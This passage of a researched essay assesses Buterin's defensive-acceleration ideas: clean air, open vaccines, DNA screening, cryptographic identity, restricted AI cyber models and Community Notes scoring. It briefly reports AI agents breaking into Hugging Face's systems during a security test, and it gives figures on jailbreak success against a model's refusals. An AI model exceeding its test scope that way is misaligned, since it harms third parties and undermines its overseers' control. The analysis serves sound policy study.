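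The light can also produce ozone, which irritates the lungs. In early measurements, Kristensen and colleagues found ozone levels too low for their instrument to detect, but they thought the question was serious enough to extend the monitoring.

Price also matters if small buildings are to install lamps without government help. On Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, the company Aerolamp offers an open-source far-ultraviolet lamp for $500, compared with about $2,000 for existing fixtures, and hopes to bring the price below $200. These are the company's own figures. If they are accurate, a clinic could buy a lamp as an ordinary piece of equipment, which is close to what Buterin has in mind.

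### Vaccines from published instructions

A month is a very short time to make a vaccine, though designing one can be quick. Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received it in March, and American regulators authorized it in December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, and publishing the design would not have shortened the trials much. Openness helps more once a vaccine is known to work, because many factories could then copy it and outsiders could check what is in it.

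RaDVaC went furthest in skipping the delay. In 2020 its founders published a recipe for a nasal vaccine made from short pieces of viral protein, and took the vaccine themselves. Anyone with modest laboratory skills could follow the recipe, so it met Buterin's standard of openness. But no large controlled trial has shown how well the vaccine prevents disease, so people who use it have to rely on the founders' reasoning.

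PopVax chose the slower route of formal trials. Soham Sankaran founded the company in 2021, partly with money from Balvi and the Gates Foundation. PopVax announced that the US government had chosen its Covid vaccine for Project NextGen, a program for improved Covid vaccines, and would run the first human trial (The Week, 2024). In March 2026, after PopVax had produced the batch for its trial, Buterin called the vaccine a real-world example of d/acc, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push*.

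The first trial has begun in Melbourne. Mint's *Biotech startup PopVax begins human trials of fridge-stable covid vaccine* reports that by 6 October 2026, 14 of 36 planned volunteers had received a dose and the company knew of no serious side effects. The vaccine uses messenger RNA, which carries instructions for cells to make a protein that trains the immune system. PopVax expects the vaccine to keep for at least nine months in an ordinary refrigerator, whereas some earlier vaccines of this type needed storage at −20°C or −80°C. That would help in places with few freezers, so it may support decentralization as much as the published design does.

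A trial of this size can find common problems but can't show whether the vaccine prevents disease. If none of the 14 volunteers had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 19 percent. With 36 volunteers and no serious reactions, it could be as high as about 8 percent. PopVax plans to publish the design only after the trial, so for now outsiders have to trust the company much as they would any other. A manufacturer copying the vaccine would need both the genetic sequence and the recipe for the fatty particles that carry the RNA into cells.

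PopVax took about five years to reach its first volunteer, while Buterin's goal is to get a vaccine to everyone within a month. Part of that time went to building a factory and developing its own lipid nanoparticles, and the company can reuse both. Regulators already let flu vaccine makers change the strain each year without repeating the large trials. If they did the same for open-source RNA vaccines, a new version could reach people much faster, though regulators would have to be willing to do this for a previously unknown virus.

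Buterin's hope for a nose spray has some support. Most injected vaccines are better at preventing severe illness than at stopping a virus from spreading, and a vaccine that acts in the nose might do both. PLOS Blogs' *A Bumper Month of Clinical Trial News (NextGen Covid Vax Update)* (2026) describes an experiment in which hamsters received a nasal vaccine, an injected RNA vaccine or a placebo, were infected, and then shared cages with unvaccinated hamsters. All the unvaccinated hamsters developed antibodies, a sign of infection, except those housed with the nasal-vaccine group.

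Results in people are further behind. By May 2026, 36 Covid vaccines that act in the nose, mouth or airways had reached human trials. Regulators in six countries had authorized five of them, but no regulator that the World Health Organization classes as stringent had approved any. One of the 36 comes close to Buterin's vision. Tanzania's National Institute for Medical Research developed it with poorer communities in mind, as nasal drops that need no refrigeration. The institute had vaccinated 169 people in an early trial but had not yet published results.

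Sankaran's company also hopes openness will persuade people who distrust vaccines, an argument it made in *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives* (2024), a talk at the Ethereum conference Devcon. This is plausible for people who suspect companies of hiding data, but openness will probably do less for the many people who would never read the data and who take their view from a doctor, a friend or a politician.

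### When the attacker moves first

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that biology favors the attacker. The attacker chooses the pathogen and the moment, and needs to succeed only once. The defenders have to notice the outbreak, understand it, make a treatment and get it to billions of people while the pathogen spreads. AI may speed up vaccine design, but it can't speed up manufacturing, trials and delivery as much. Buterin lists a "super-plague" among the ways an AI might take over the world.

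The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose 100 people are infected before anyone notices, each case infects 3 others, and each round of infection takes five days. The sixth round, a month later, would produce 72,900 new cases, or about 1.6 million if each case infected 5 others. Even a vaccine that met Buterin's one-month goal would arrive when the outbreak was already catastrophic.

Clean air is the best response because it can be in place before an outbreak and works without knowing what the pathogen is. Filters catch particles by size, whatever virus they carry, and ultraviolet light damages even viruses that nobody has sequenced. If clean air halved transmission, the same 100 cases would lead to about 1,100 new cases in the sixth round instead of 72,900, or about 24,000 instead of 1.6 million in the harder case. Clean air would not end the outbreak in either case, but it would slow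 it enough to make a one-month vaccine worth having.

The reply depends on the halving, which no trial has shown. It also covers only airborne diseases, which are the most likely to cause a fast pandemic, and not those spread by touch, food or insects. Buildings also need the equipment before an attack, when few people feel an urgent need to pay for it. Hendrycks and his coauthors are probably right about the balance today, when most buildings have neither strong filters nor lamps. Clean air could improve that balance but has not yet done so. A pathogen could also be bad enough to defeat every layer of defense, so there is still a strong case for making such pathogens harder to obtain.

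### A choke point for DNA

Buterin wrote in 2023 that anyone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the finished material within five days. He gave this as a reason to worry but did not propose the most obvious precaution, DNA-synthesis screening, in which a company compares each order with a database of dangerous viruses and toxins and checks who the customer is. If the order looks dangerous and the customer has no good reason for it, the company refuses.

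Screening orders protects people without monitoring everyone, and it lets nearly all researchers work without interference. But careful screening by one company achieves little if customers can order from a careless one. Suppose 38 companies each independently catch a dangerous order nine times out of ten. A buyer who tried them all would still have about a 98 percent chance of finding one that let it through. Screening is less reliable than this in practice. In 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them.

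Better software would help, and so would a law requiring every DNA synthesis provider to screen orders. Both would strengthen a central point of control, whereas Buterin usually prefers decentralized defenses. Whoever decides which sequences go on the list could also block legitimate work. Vaccine developers need pieces of dangerous viruses, so a badly run list could slow vaccine development.

Local vaccine production sharpens the conflict because it also needs DNA, which serves as the template for making messenger RNA. To produce a new vaccine within weeks, hospitals everywhere would need templates quickly, perhaps from benchtop machines that make DNA. Thousands of these machines would be harder to supervise than a few dozen companies. Manufacturers could build screening into each machine, but then every hospital would depend on the manufacturers' software and their list of dangerous sequences.

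Cryptography can reduce some of the drawbacks of screening. SecureDNA, a free screening system, lets a provider check an order without revealing the customer's sequence or the full list of dangerous ones. This solves the privacy problem, but someone still has to write the list. Several independent scientific bodies could share that job, with a quick appeal for researchers who think a refusal is wrong. Screening would still be a central rule, but a much narrower one than a ban on research or the constant surveillance of Bostrom's freedom tag. That seems worth accepting for a technology that a few people could use to do irreversible harm.

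### Who pays

Nielsen asked how d/acc would pay for safety, pointing to the small share of the value that Covid vaccine makers kept. Economists led by Juan Camilo Castillo estimated in *Science* in 2021 that each course of vaccine was worth more than $5,800 to the world, while governments were paying $6 to $40 for it. Even at the highest price, the makers received less than 1 percent of the value.

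Clean air should be easier to pay for, since a school might buy filters anyway to keep out smoke and pollen and to reduce absences. Buterin also points out that several Balvi grantees run successful businesses on open-source work. PopVax is developing cancer treatments alongside its vaccines, and sales of the treatments could in time pay for some of the work it gives away. But a company that relies on other products to pay for its vaccines will be tempted to put those products first.

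Buterin wants better public goods funding for projects with no natural customer. He takes seriously the criticism that governments have used public goods as an excuse for heavy-handed planning, and he answers it with neutral rules that no single body controls. He also takes seriously the concern that the money goes to whatever sounds good and to insiders who are skilled at asking for it, which is harder to address. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, lets a group of expert voters reward projects after they have proved useful. This makes funding less of a popularity contest, but it also rewards people who know the voters.

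He tries to avoid both problems with deep funding, in which jurors compare some pairs of projects and competing AI models estimate the rest. Suppose sponsors put up $1 million to reward the work behind a vaccine that ended an outbreak. If the jurors judge that the fatty particles mattered three times as much as the design of the viral protein, the particle team gets $750,000 and the protein team gets $250,000. If they also judge that the particle team owed 40 percent of its success to an older manufacturing method, $300,000 of its share goes to the people who developed that method. Suppose one AI model had given the particles 90 percent of the credit and another had given them 60 percent. An equal mix of the two matches the jurors' 75 percent, so the system uses that mix for the many comparisons that no juror has time to make.

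Retroactive funding is a sensible way to find the forgotten laboratory whose method everyone uses. It suits preparedness less well, because it works backward from a visible success. If filters and early monitoring stop an outbreak at 50 cases, most people will never know there was anything to reward. Vaccine developers also have to pay for factories and trials before the money arrives, so a promise of later funding helps only if investors believe it.

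A more direct answer to Nielsen's question is to guarantee a market in advance. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, so that manufacturers knew before building capacity that they would have a market. Buyers could make a similar promise for pandemic vaccines, on the condition that the winner publish its design and let any qualified factory copy it. The manufacturer would then profit from the promised payments instead of a patent, which would remove much of the conflict between rewarding defense and spreading it.

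Such a promise would need a few governments or very rich donors, so the choice of what to fund would stay centralized. Balvi has the same weakness on a smaller scale. But funders who pay for a public recipe can't withdraw it later, so they have much less lasting power over the people it protects than the owner of a satellite network has over its users.

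## Cyber defense: wallets, private identity and restricted AI models

A few people with one engineered virus could overwhelm the defenses of whole countries. Cryptography, the mathematics of codes and digital signatures, gives the defender the advantage instead, because a calculation that takes a phone a fraction of a second can stop an attacker who has every computer on Earth. Buterin therefore treats it as the model for decentralized defense.

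### Why cryptography is the model

The owner of cryptocurrency needs a secret key, a very long number, to spend it. With ordinary computers, the best known attack on an Ethereum key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about 11 trillion years. Making the key two binary digits longer would double that time and add almost no work for the owner.

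Anyone can create a cryptographic key without registering with a company or a government. Cryptography therefore meets both of d/acc's requirements, defense and decentralization. Neither Starlink nor DNA screening meets both. Buterin writes in *My techno-optimism* that such tools protect people without "centralized choke points that impose their own definitions of who is good and bad".

Most hackers steal the key from the owner's computer or trick the owner into using it, rather than attack the mathematics. Buterin lists several defenses against this, including phone chips that stay secure even if someone hacks the rest of the phone, operating systems such as GrapheneOS that are harder to break into, and physical devices that replace passwords.

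He also describes setbacks. More websites now make people log in before reading anything, and some block the private connections that hide a visitor's location. These practices weaken his hope, based on a prediction by the economist David Friedman, that cryptography would keep online life private while surveillance spread in the physical world.

### Proving citizenship without giving a name

Websites have good reason to check who their users are, because otherwise one person can open a thousand accounts and swing a vote. They usually either collect identity documents, which creates a database that thieves would want, or block whole countries. Buterin suggests that people could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they hold a valid passport from a given country without revealing which citizen they are.

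Modern passports have a chip that stores the holder's details and photograph. The government calculates a hash of this data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter, and signs the hash with a secret key. It also publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check the signature but not forge one.

The holder scans the printed lines of the passport with a phone, which unlocks the chip, and the phone reads the signed data. It then produces a proof that it has a passport file with these properties:

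- The signature matches one of the country's published keys.
- The nationality field names that country.
- The passport has not expired.

The website receives the proof and the name of the country. The holder's name, photograph, date of birth and passport number stay on the phone.

In many of these systems, the software turns the whole list of checks into equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x + 1. The equations hold only if every check succeeds. If one check fails, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials, and two different polynomials whose highest power is a million can be equal for at most a million values of x. The software tests the equations at a random value out of about 10⁷⁶, so a false proof has roughly a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing. The phone also mixes in random numbers so that the values it sends reveal nothing about the passport.

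To catch double use, the phone calculates one more number and proves that it did so correctly:

code = hash(secret value from the passport, name of the website)

If someone tries to vote twice with one passport on the same website, both attempts produce the same code and the website rejects the second. On another website the same passport gives a different code, so the operators of the two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor.

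The "secret value" is the weak point, because the government that issued the passport has all of its data. If the code depends only on that data, officials can calculate every citizen's code for a website and see who took part. At a million codes a second, calculating the codes for 50 million passports would take 50 seconds. The phone can add its own secret, but then people could vote again with a new secret. One solution is to let each passport register only once. Officials can then learn who registered but not what they did afterward.

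Passports also don't match people one-to-one. Dual citizens have two, many people have none, and a government could issue passports to people who don't exist. The cryptography means no company has to collect everyone's documents, but a website that uses these proofs for a vote still has to trust each government not to invent voters.

Buterin's own example, Zupass, relies on event tickets instead of government ID. Hundreds of people used it at Zuzalu, a gathering he helped start in 2023, and thousands later used it at an Ethereum conference. They could prove that they held a ticket, or vote in an anonymous poll, without revealing who they were. The apps Self and ZKPassport apply the idea to government passports. Google has built zero-knowledge age checks into its phone wallet, so people can prove they are over 18 without giving their birthday. World, a company Sam Altman co-founded, scans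 people's irises to check that each is a different human being, and so replaces the government as issuer.

Buterin has become more cautious about private identity systems. In June 2025 he warned that even a perfectly private identity can reduce freedom if everyone gets exactly one. People today keep separate accounts for work, friends and politics, and a strict limit of one each would end that. An employer or a government could also force someone to hand over the secret that connects all their activity. He prefers a system with many issuers, none mandatory for everyone, even though a determined person may get a few extra identities.

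### How much thieves take

Buterin cites cryptocurrency as evidence that good cyber defense is possible. Anyone who could hack the wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars, yet he wrote in 2023 that most of that money "has remained un-stolen for over a decade".

The claim still holds. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that thieves took about $3.4 billion in 2025, a little over 0.1 percent of the roughly $3 trillion that all cryptocurrencies were worth at the end of that year. At that rate they would take about 1 percent in ten years. Earlier losses were sometimes a much larger share. When the exchange Mt. Gox collapsed in 2014, about 650,000 bitcoins were missing, some 5 percent of all that existed.

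Nearly half of the 2025 total came from one theft. On 21 February, hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange where customers buy and sell cryptocurrency, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several employees to approve each payment. The hackers got around this requirement without breaking any cryptography. They got into the computer of a developer who worked on the wallet software and changed the web page where the employees reviewed payments. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction the employees signed gave the hackers control of the wallet.

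The theft partly supports Buterin, since an exchange that holds billions for its customers is a single point of failure that attracts the best thieves. But Bybit already required several people to approve payments, and this didn't help because they all relied on the same web page. Extra signers add protection only if they check payments in different ways.

People who hold their own keys also lose money. Chainalysis counted about 80,000 victims of thefts from personal wallets in 2025, who lost $713 million, an average of about $8,900 each. Many other owners lose their keys. Chainalysis has estimated that about a fifth of all bitcoins are in wallets that nobody can open any more. An owner without the keys is locked out just as a thief would be, and no bank can reverse the mistake. Buterin said in a post covered in The Block's *Don't rush anything* (2026) that he has lost more to botched moves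 between wallets than to hackers.

His answer is the social recovery wallet, whose owner names several guardians, such as friends or relatives, who can together restore access. Suppose any three of five guardians are enough, and each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when needed. The chance that too few respond is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single guardian. A thief who has a 10 percent chance of fooling each guardian also has about a 0.9 percent chance of fooling three. The wallet therefore protects better against both lost access and theft, and no company is involved. As at Bybit, the calculation fails if one trick can fool all the guardians at once.

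### Proving that code works

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves correctly on every input, whereas testing checks it on only some. For a wallet, the proof might show that no sequence of payments can exceed the owner's daily limit. Testing can't establish this because a single amount in an Ethereum program can have about 10⁷⁷ values.

In formal verification, a person writes a statement about a program in a formal language, someone constructs a proof, and a small checking program confirms every step. For decades the proofs took too much work for most software. In 2009 researchers proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly one working day per person for every two lines.

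AI could make formal verification much cheaper, because its mistakes do little harm when a reliable program checks every step of a proof. Inabinet (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* that Buterin argued in a post of 18 May 2026 that AI-assisted formal verification would become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. Much of the debate at the time was about how easily AI finds flaws, but Buterin was pointing to a use of AI that helps defenders more than attackers, since an attacker gains little from a proof that a program is safe.

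The proofs completed so far cover small, critical programs. Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering company, reports in *We Verified the Verifier* (2025) that it proved the correctness of the program the ZKsync network uses to check its zero-knowledge proofs. The company calls this the first formal proof of its kind for a live system. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, lists the next targets, such as proving that a vault never pays out more than people deposited.

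A proof can't show that someone chose the right statement to prove. Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments, uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each payment follows the rules. A mistake in the rules themselves could have let somebody create fake coins with valid proofs. Zcash's developers fixed the mistake, but the privacy of payments would also hide counterfeiting, and Bankless notes that the developers couldn't prove that nobody had exploited it.

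Formal verification of Bybit's wallet wouldn't have stopped the theft either, because the authorized people had signed the transaction. A program on each signer's own computer might have stopped it by explaining in plain words what the transaction would do. Such a program would have been quite cheap, and no central body would have had to run it.

### AI that finds flaws

AI models that can find flaws in code help both defenders and attackers, because both need to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, thinks attackers have the advantage for now. It believes that the cost of finding and exploiting flaws is falling exponentially and that most attackers adapt faster than most defenders.

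Defenders can still win if they search first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each complete search with a given model has a 90 percent chance of finding each flaw. An attacker who searches first finds about 90. If the developer has already searched once and fixed everything found, about 10 flaws remain. After three rounds of searching and fixing, there is about a 10 percent chance that any remain. This assumes that the searches are independent. A flaw that the model can never find would survive them all, but an attacker with the same model wouldn't find it either. The main danger therefore comes from attackers with a better model and developers who never search.

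This is the reasoning behind releasing strong models to defenders first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In tests against a hardened browser, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test, on 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, Astra discovered and used two more that nobody had reported. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the maintainers so the flaws could be fixed.

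OpenAI produced these results itself, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that delayed its product. It gave a small group of testers Astra's full cyber abilities and planned to include more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses dangerous requests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying customers were due to receive the model within days.

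Refusals only partly block misuse. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the attempts to trick it in OpenAI's own test set, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI also runs separate filters and looks for suspicious accounts, so a real attacker would have to get past those too.

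The filters also stop well-intentioned users, and OpenAI expected them to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that a month earlier, the company had released a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders, many of whom had complained that AI models kept refusing their requests.

### Who counts as a defender

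In 2025, a group of policy researchers developed a general scheme of this kind, called differential access. Under it, the developer measures how dangerous a model's cyber abilities are, then decides which organizations should have them based on how securely each could use them and how much others depend on that organization.

| Approach | When a developer would use it | Who gets access | Main drawback |
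|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The abilities are modest, or similar to those of free models | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Criminals can use the model too |
| Manage access | The abilities are useful but risky | Different groups get different abilities, after checks | Checks are slow and complicated |
| Deny by default | The model could give a small group the power of a state | A few carefully chosen defenders | Everyone else falls behind |

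Astra's full version began close to "deny by default", and Daybreak Blue would move it toward "manage access". The scheme closely resembles differential technology development because both try to change who is prepared and when. Under the scheme, even the strictest developer should look for ways to give defenders an advantage. Its designers warn that if nobody outside the laboratories can prepare, a single stolen model could catch everyone unprepared.

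d/acc also treats the organization that decides who gets access to a restricted model as a potential danger. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's testers include the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies, so outsiders cannot check its choices. Governments have networks to protect, but they also have agencies that break into other people's. OpenAI sells defensive cybersecurity and considers it an important source of revenue, so it has a financial interest in who qualifies.

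OpenAI also has to contain the model itself. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra wasn't involved, and Astra made no such attempt when OpenAI later ran a simulated version of the test. Still, the episode shows that the holder of a strong model can become an attacker without meaning to, a risk that the scheme's test for choosing trustworthy users doesn't cover.

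The criteria also favor the powerful, putting large software companies first because they have skilled staff and millions of users. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used open-source program may matter just as much and have no security staff. The scheme's designers recognize this and suggest early access for open-source developers. Schools, hospitals and water utilities are harder to help because many face attacks but have nobody who could use the model.

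Still, giving a few chosen defenders access can protect many other people. If a browser's developers use Astra to find a flaw and publish the repair, everyone who uses the browser benefits, including people whom OpenAI would never have approved for access. D/acc's supporters could accept restricted access more easily if it depended on publishing the repairs, because defenders who kept the flaws secret could use them as weapons. It would also help if the list of testers were public and if several competing laboratories chose testers independently.

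### How long selection can hold

Defenders chosen to use a restricted model lose their advantage once anyone can download an equally capable one. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so users can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that these models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as models from February. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model from November 2025.

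A lead of a few months over open models matters because users install patches slowly. Suppose defenders with early access to a restricted model need two months to find and fix the flaws in a popular program, and each month after that, 30 percent of the remaining users install the patch. If open models catch up after 4 months, 49 percent of users are still exposed, compared with 17 percent if they catch up after 7 months. Some machines, such as old hospital equipment, may never get a patch.

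If the same gap applied to Astra, an open model would match it between about January and April 2027, though AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict this. Two restricted or closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came after the models that GLM-5.2 matched, and in April 2026 they made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. In *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, Figueiredo (2026) reported that Andrew Strait, an AISI official, gave a similar range of five to seven months in June. She also wrote that open models could soon have abilities similar to those of Mythos.

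Later evidence suggests that the hardest skills spread more slowly. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, on turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 also didn't refuse to help with attacks. For the most dangerous work, the advantage may therefore last longer than a few months, though AISI's tests didn't try to get the best performance out of the open models and probably understated their abilities slightly.

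One way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. Keeping the strongest cyber answers from most users probably slows this down, because outsiders can't train on answers they can't see.

Open models are also cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's better model, but repeated attempts won't help if the model isn't capable of one of the steps.

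Buterin counts AI models that run on people's own computers among the "sanctuary technologies" he called for in March 2026, open tools that people can keep using under pressure from governments or companies. A local model keeps its user's questions private, and no company can change it or switch it off. AISI recognizes these benefits, but the same lack of control means nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it.

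An open model that is good at hacking spreads power without favoring defense, so it meets only half of Buterin's standard. Restricted access favors defense while the restriction holds, but it concentrates power in a few companies. D/acc works best here if defenders use the months of restricted access to publish fixes and verified code, which stay useful to everyone after the restriction fails.

### When the mathematics weakens

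Even cryptography depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. The evidence is that many clever people have tried to solve them and failed, and people are now using AI to try as well.

In October 2026, the day after OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake warned that someone might break the signatures that protect most wallets before large quantum computers arrive. He thought this could happen within months in the worst case, and advised people to move their funds calmly to new addresses. This helps because an attacker would need the owner's public key. An Ethereum address is a hash of that key, and the key becomes visible only when the owner signs a first payment.

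Buterin agreed with the worry but told people not to rush, since a hurried move can lose everything. He also doubted lattice-based cryptography, the replacement engineers plan to use, which relies on the difficulty of finding short distances in grids with hundreds of dimensions. He thought there was a good chance that lattices "will take serious hits from the next two years of AI math". The Block reports that he preferred methods that need only hashes where possible, and advised developers to keep encrypted messages off blockchains. Anyone can copy a blockchain today and decrypt the messages years later.

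The hash-based signatures he prefers are much larger than the ones Ethereum wallets use now. The smallest in the American standard takes 7,856 bytes, about 120 times as much. Hashes also don't provide a practical way for strangers to agree on a secret key, so they can't replace lattices everywhere.

Within two months, Anthropic reported a weakness in lattice-based encryption. Its unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. As a made-up example, suppose the old attack takes 2^n steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^(n/2 + 1,000). The new attack is faster only when n is above 2,000. At n = 256, it takes 2^1,128 steps instead of 2^256.

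Buterin's forecast was about the security of real keys, so the discovery did not yet confirm it. He called the result "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". CIRG, a group that assessed the papers, expected improvements soon but couldn't tell whether they would ever threaten keys of ordinary size. It recommended combining two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of failing within a decade, the chance that both failed would be 0.25 percent.

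On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. Eight technology companies backed the government's call to upgrade encryption systems. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that it had received a briefing and wrote, "No, we can't give you all the details yet" (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*).

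Buterin objected to this approach. He wanted researchers to publish their results, or at least name the affected algorithms and the scale of the problem if a result was too dangerous to publish. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Better Disclosure of Cryptographic Advances* quotes his complaint that the hints were turning cryptography into "a toxic social game" in which people seek favor with whoever might leak to them. He compared this with the handling of ordinary software flaws, where the finder warns the developers privately and publishes after the flaw is fixed.

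The comparison only partly supports him. One company can repair its browser before anyone hears of the flaw, but nobody can quietly replace an algorithm that banks, phones and wallets all use. Naming the algorithm would also tell attackers where to look, though only a handful of algorithms protect most of the internet, so this wouldn't save them much work. Timing is a better argument for openness. American and British officials want the move to new encryption finished by the start of 2031, about four years away. If other developers' models catch up in mathematics half as fast as they have on AISI's cyber tasks, they could find the same weaknesses in little more than a year, before most users of the old algorithms have switched.

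## Information defense: Community Notes and prediction markets

Information defense is harder than stopping wallet thieves because people often disagree about who the attacker is. As an example, Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the most committed Bitcoin supporters call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer, so anyone who built a scam filter would have to decide whether to block him.

The usual solution is to let an authority, such as a government, a platform's moderators or professional fact-checkers, decide what is true. Buterin objects that this means "pre-assuming an authority that knows what is true and false", and that people have often confidently labeled something misinformation that turned out to be true. Even an authority that was always right couldn't protect people who didn't believe it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites an American survey in which about 70 percent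 of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favor one side.

Information defense therefore needs judgments that opposing groups will accept. Buterin's two favorite tools for producing them are Community Notes, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, and prediction markets, where people lose money when they bet wrong.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Everyone else sees a note only if it scores well enough. At first, at least 84 percent of a note's ratings had to be "helpful", a standard that a large or well-organized group could meet on its own.

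Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced the rule with a model that predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are:

- μ, the average tendency of all raters to say "helpful"
- i_u, how lenient this rater is
- i_n, how helpful this note is
- f_u and f_n, the viewpoints of the rater and the note, whose product is positive when they match and negative when they clash

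The algorithm chooses the values that bring its predicted ratings closest to the real ones. It infers viewpoints from which users rate the same notes alike, without any data on who is on the left or the right. In *What do I think about Community Notes?* (2023), Buterin found that in English these viewpoints closely match the political spectrum. Twitter showed a note if its helpfulness, i_n, was at least 0.40.

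Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and raters on the left have a viewpoint of −1 and those on the right +1. Three made-up notes would then fare as follows.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Share of all ratings | Helpfulness (i_n) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.30 | Hidden |
| B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.50 | Shown |
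| C | 40 of 40 | No ratings | 100% | 0.13 | Hidden |

For note A, the model must predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right. A helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of −0.5 fit exactly, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Most of the note's popularity therefore counts as partisanship. Both sides rated note B equally well, so its viewpoint is zero and its full 0.5 margin over the average counts as helpfulness. The old 84 percent rule would have shown A and hidden B.

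Note C is harder to score because only one side has rated it. Its helpfulness and its match with the left must add up to 0.8, but the ratings don't determine how to divide that number. Wojcik and colleagues settled this by penalizing large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for viewpoints. The total penalty is smallest when helpfulness gets 0.13 and the match gets 0.67. With equal penalties, each would get 0.40 and the note would just pass. The team chose unequal penalties because it preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones.

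Buterin wasn't sure that the formula would lower the scores of polarizing notes as intended, so he wrote a simplified version and ran it 100 times. He gave two groups of notes the same average rating, but made one group much more popular with its own side and unpopular with the other. The polarizing notes scored 0.22 on average and the others 0.30. The formula therefore penalizes partisanship, but a very popular partisan note could still outscore a mediocre neutral one, since a separate group of neutral notes averaged 0.09.

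The live system is much more complicated. It repeats the calculation with extreme invented votes added, to see how far a few ratings could move the result. If many raters reject a note for the same stated reason, the threshold rises to 0.50. By August 2023 the code ran to 6,282 lines. Buterin called it an engineer's algorithm, built by trial and error. He would have preferred an economist's algorithm, with simple rules and a proven limit on the damage a cheater could do.

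### What notes change

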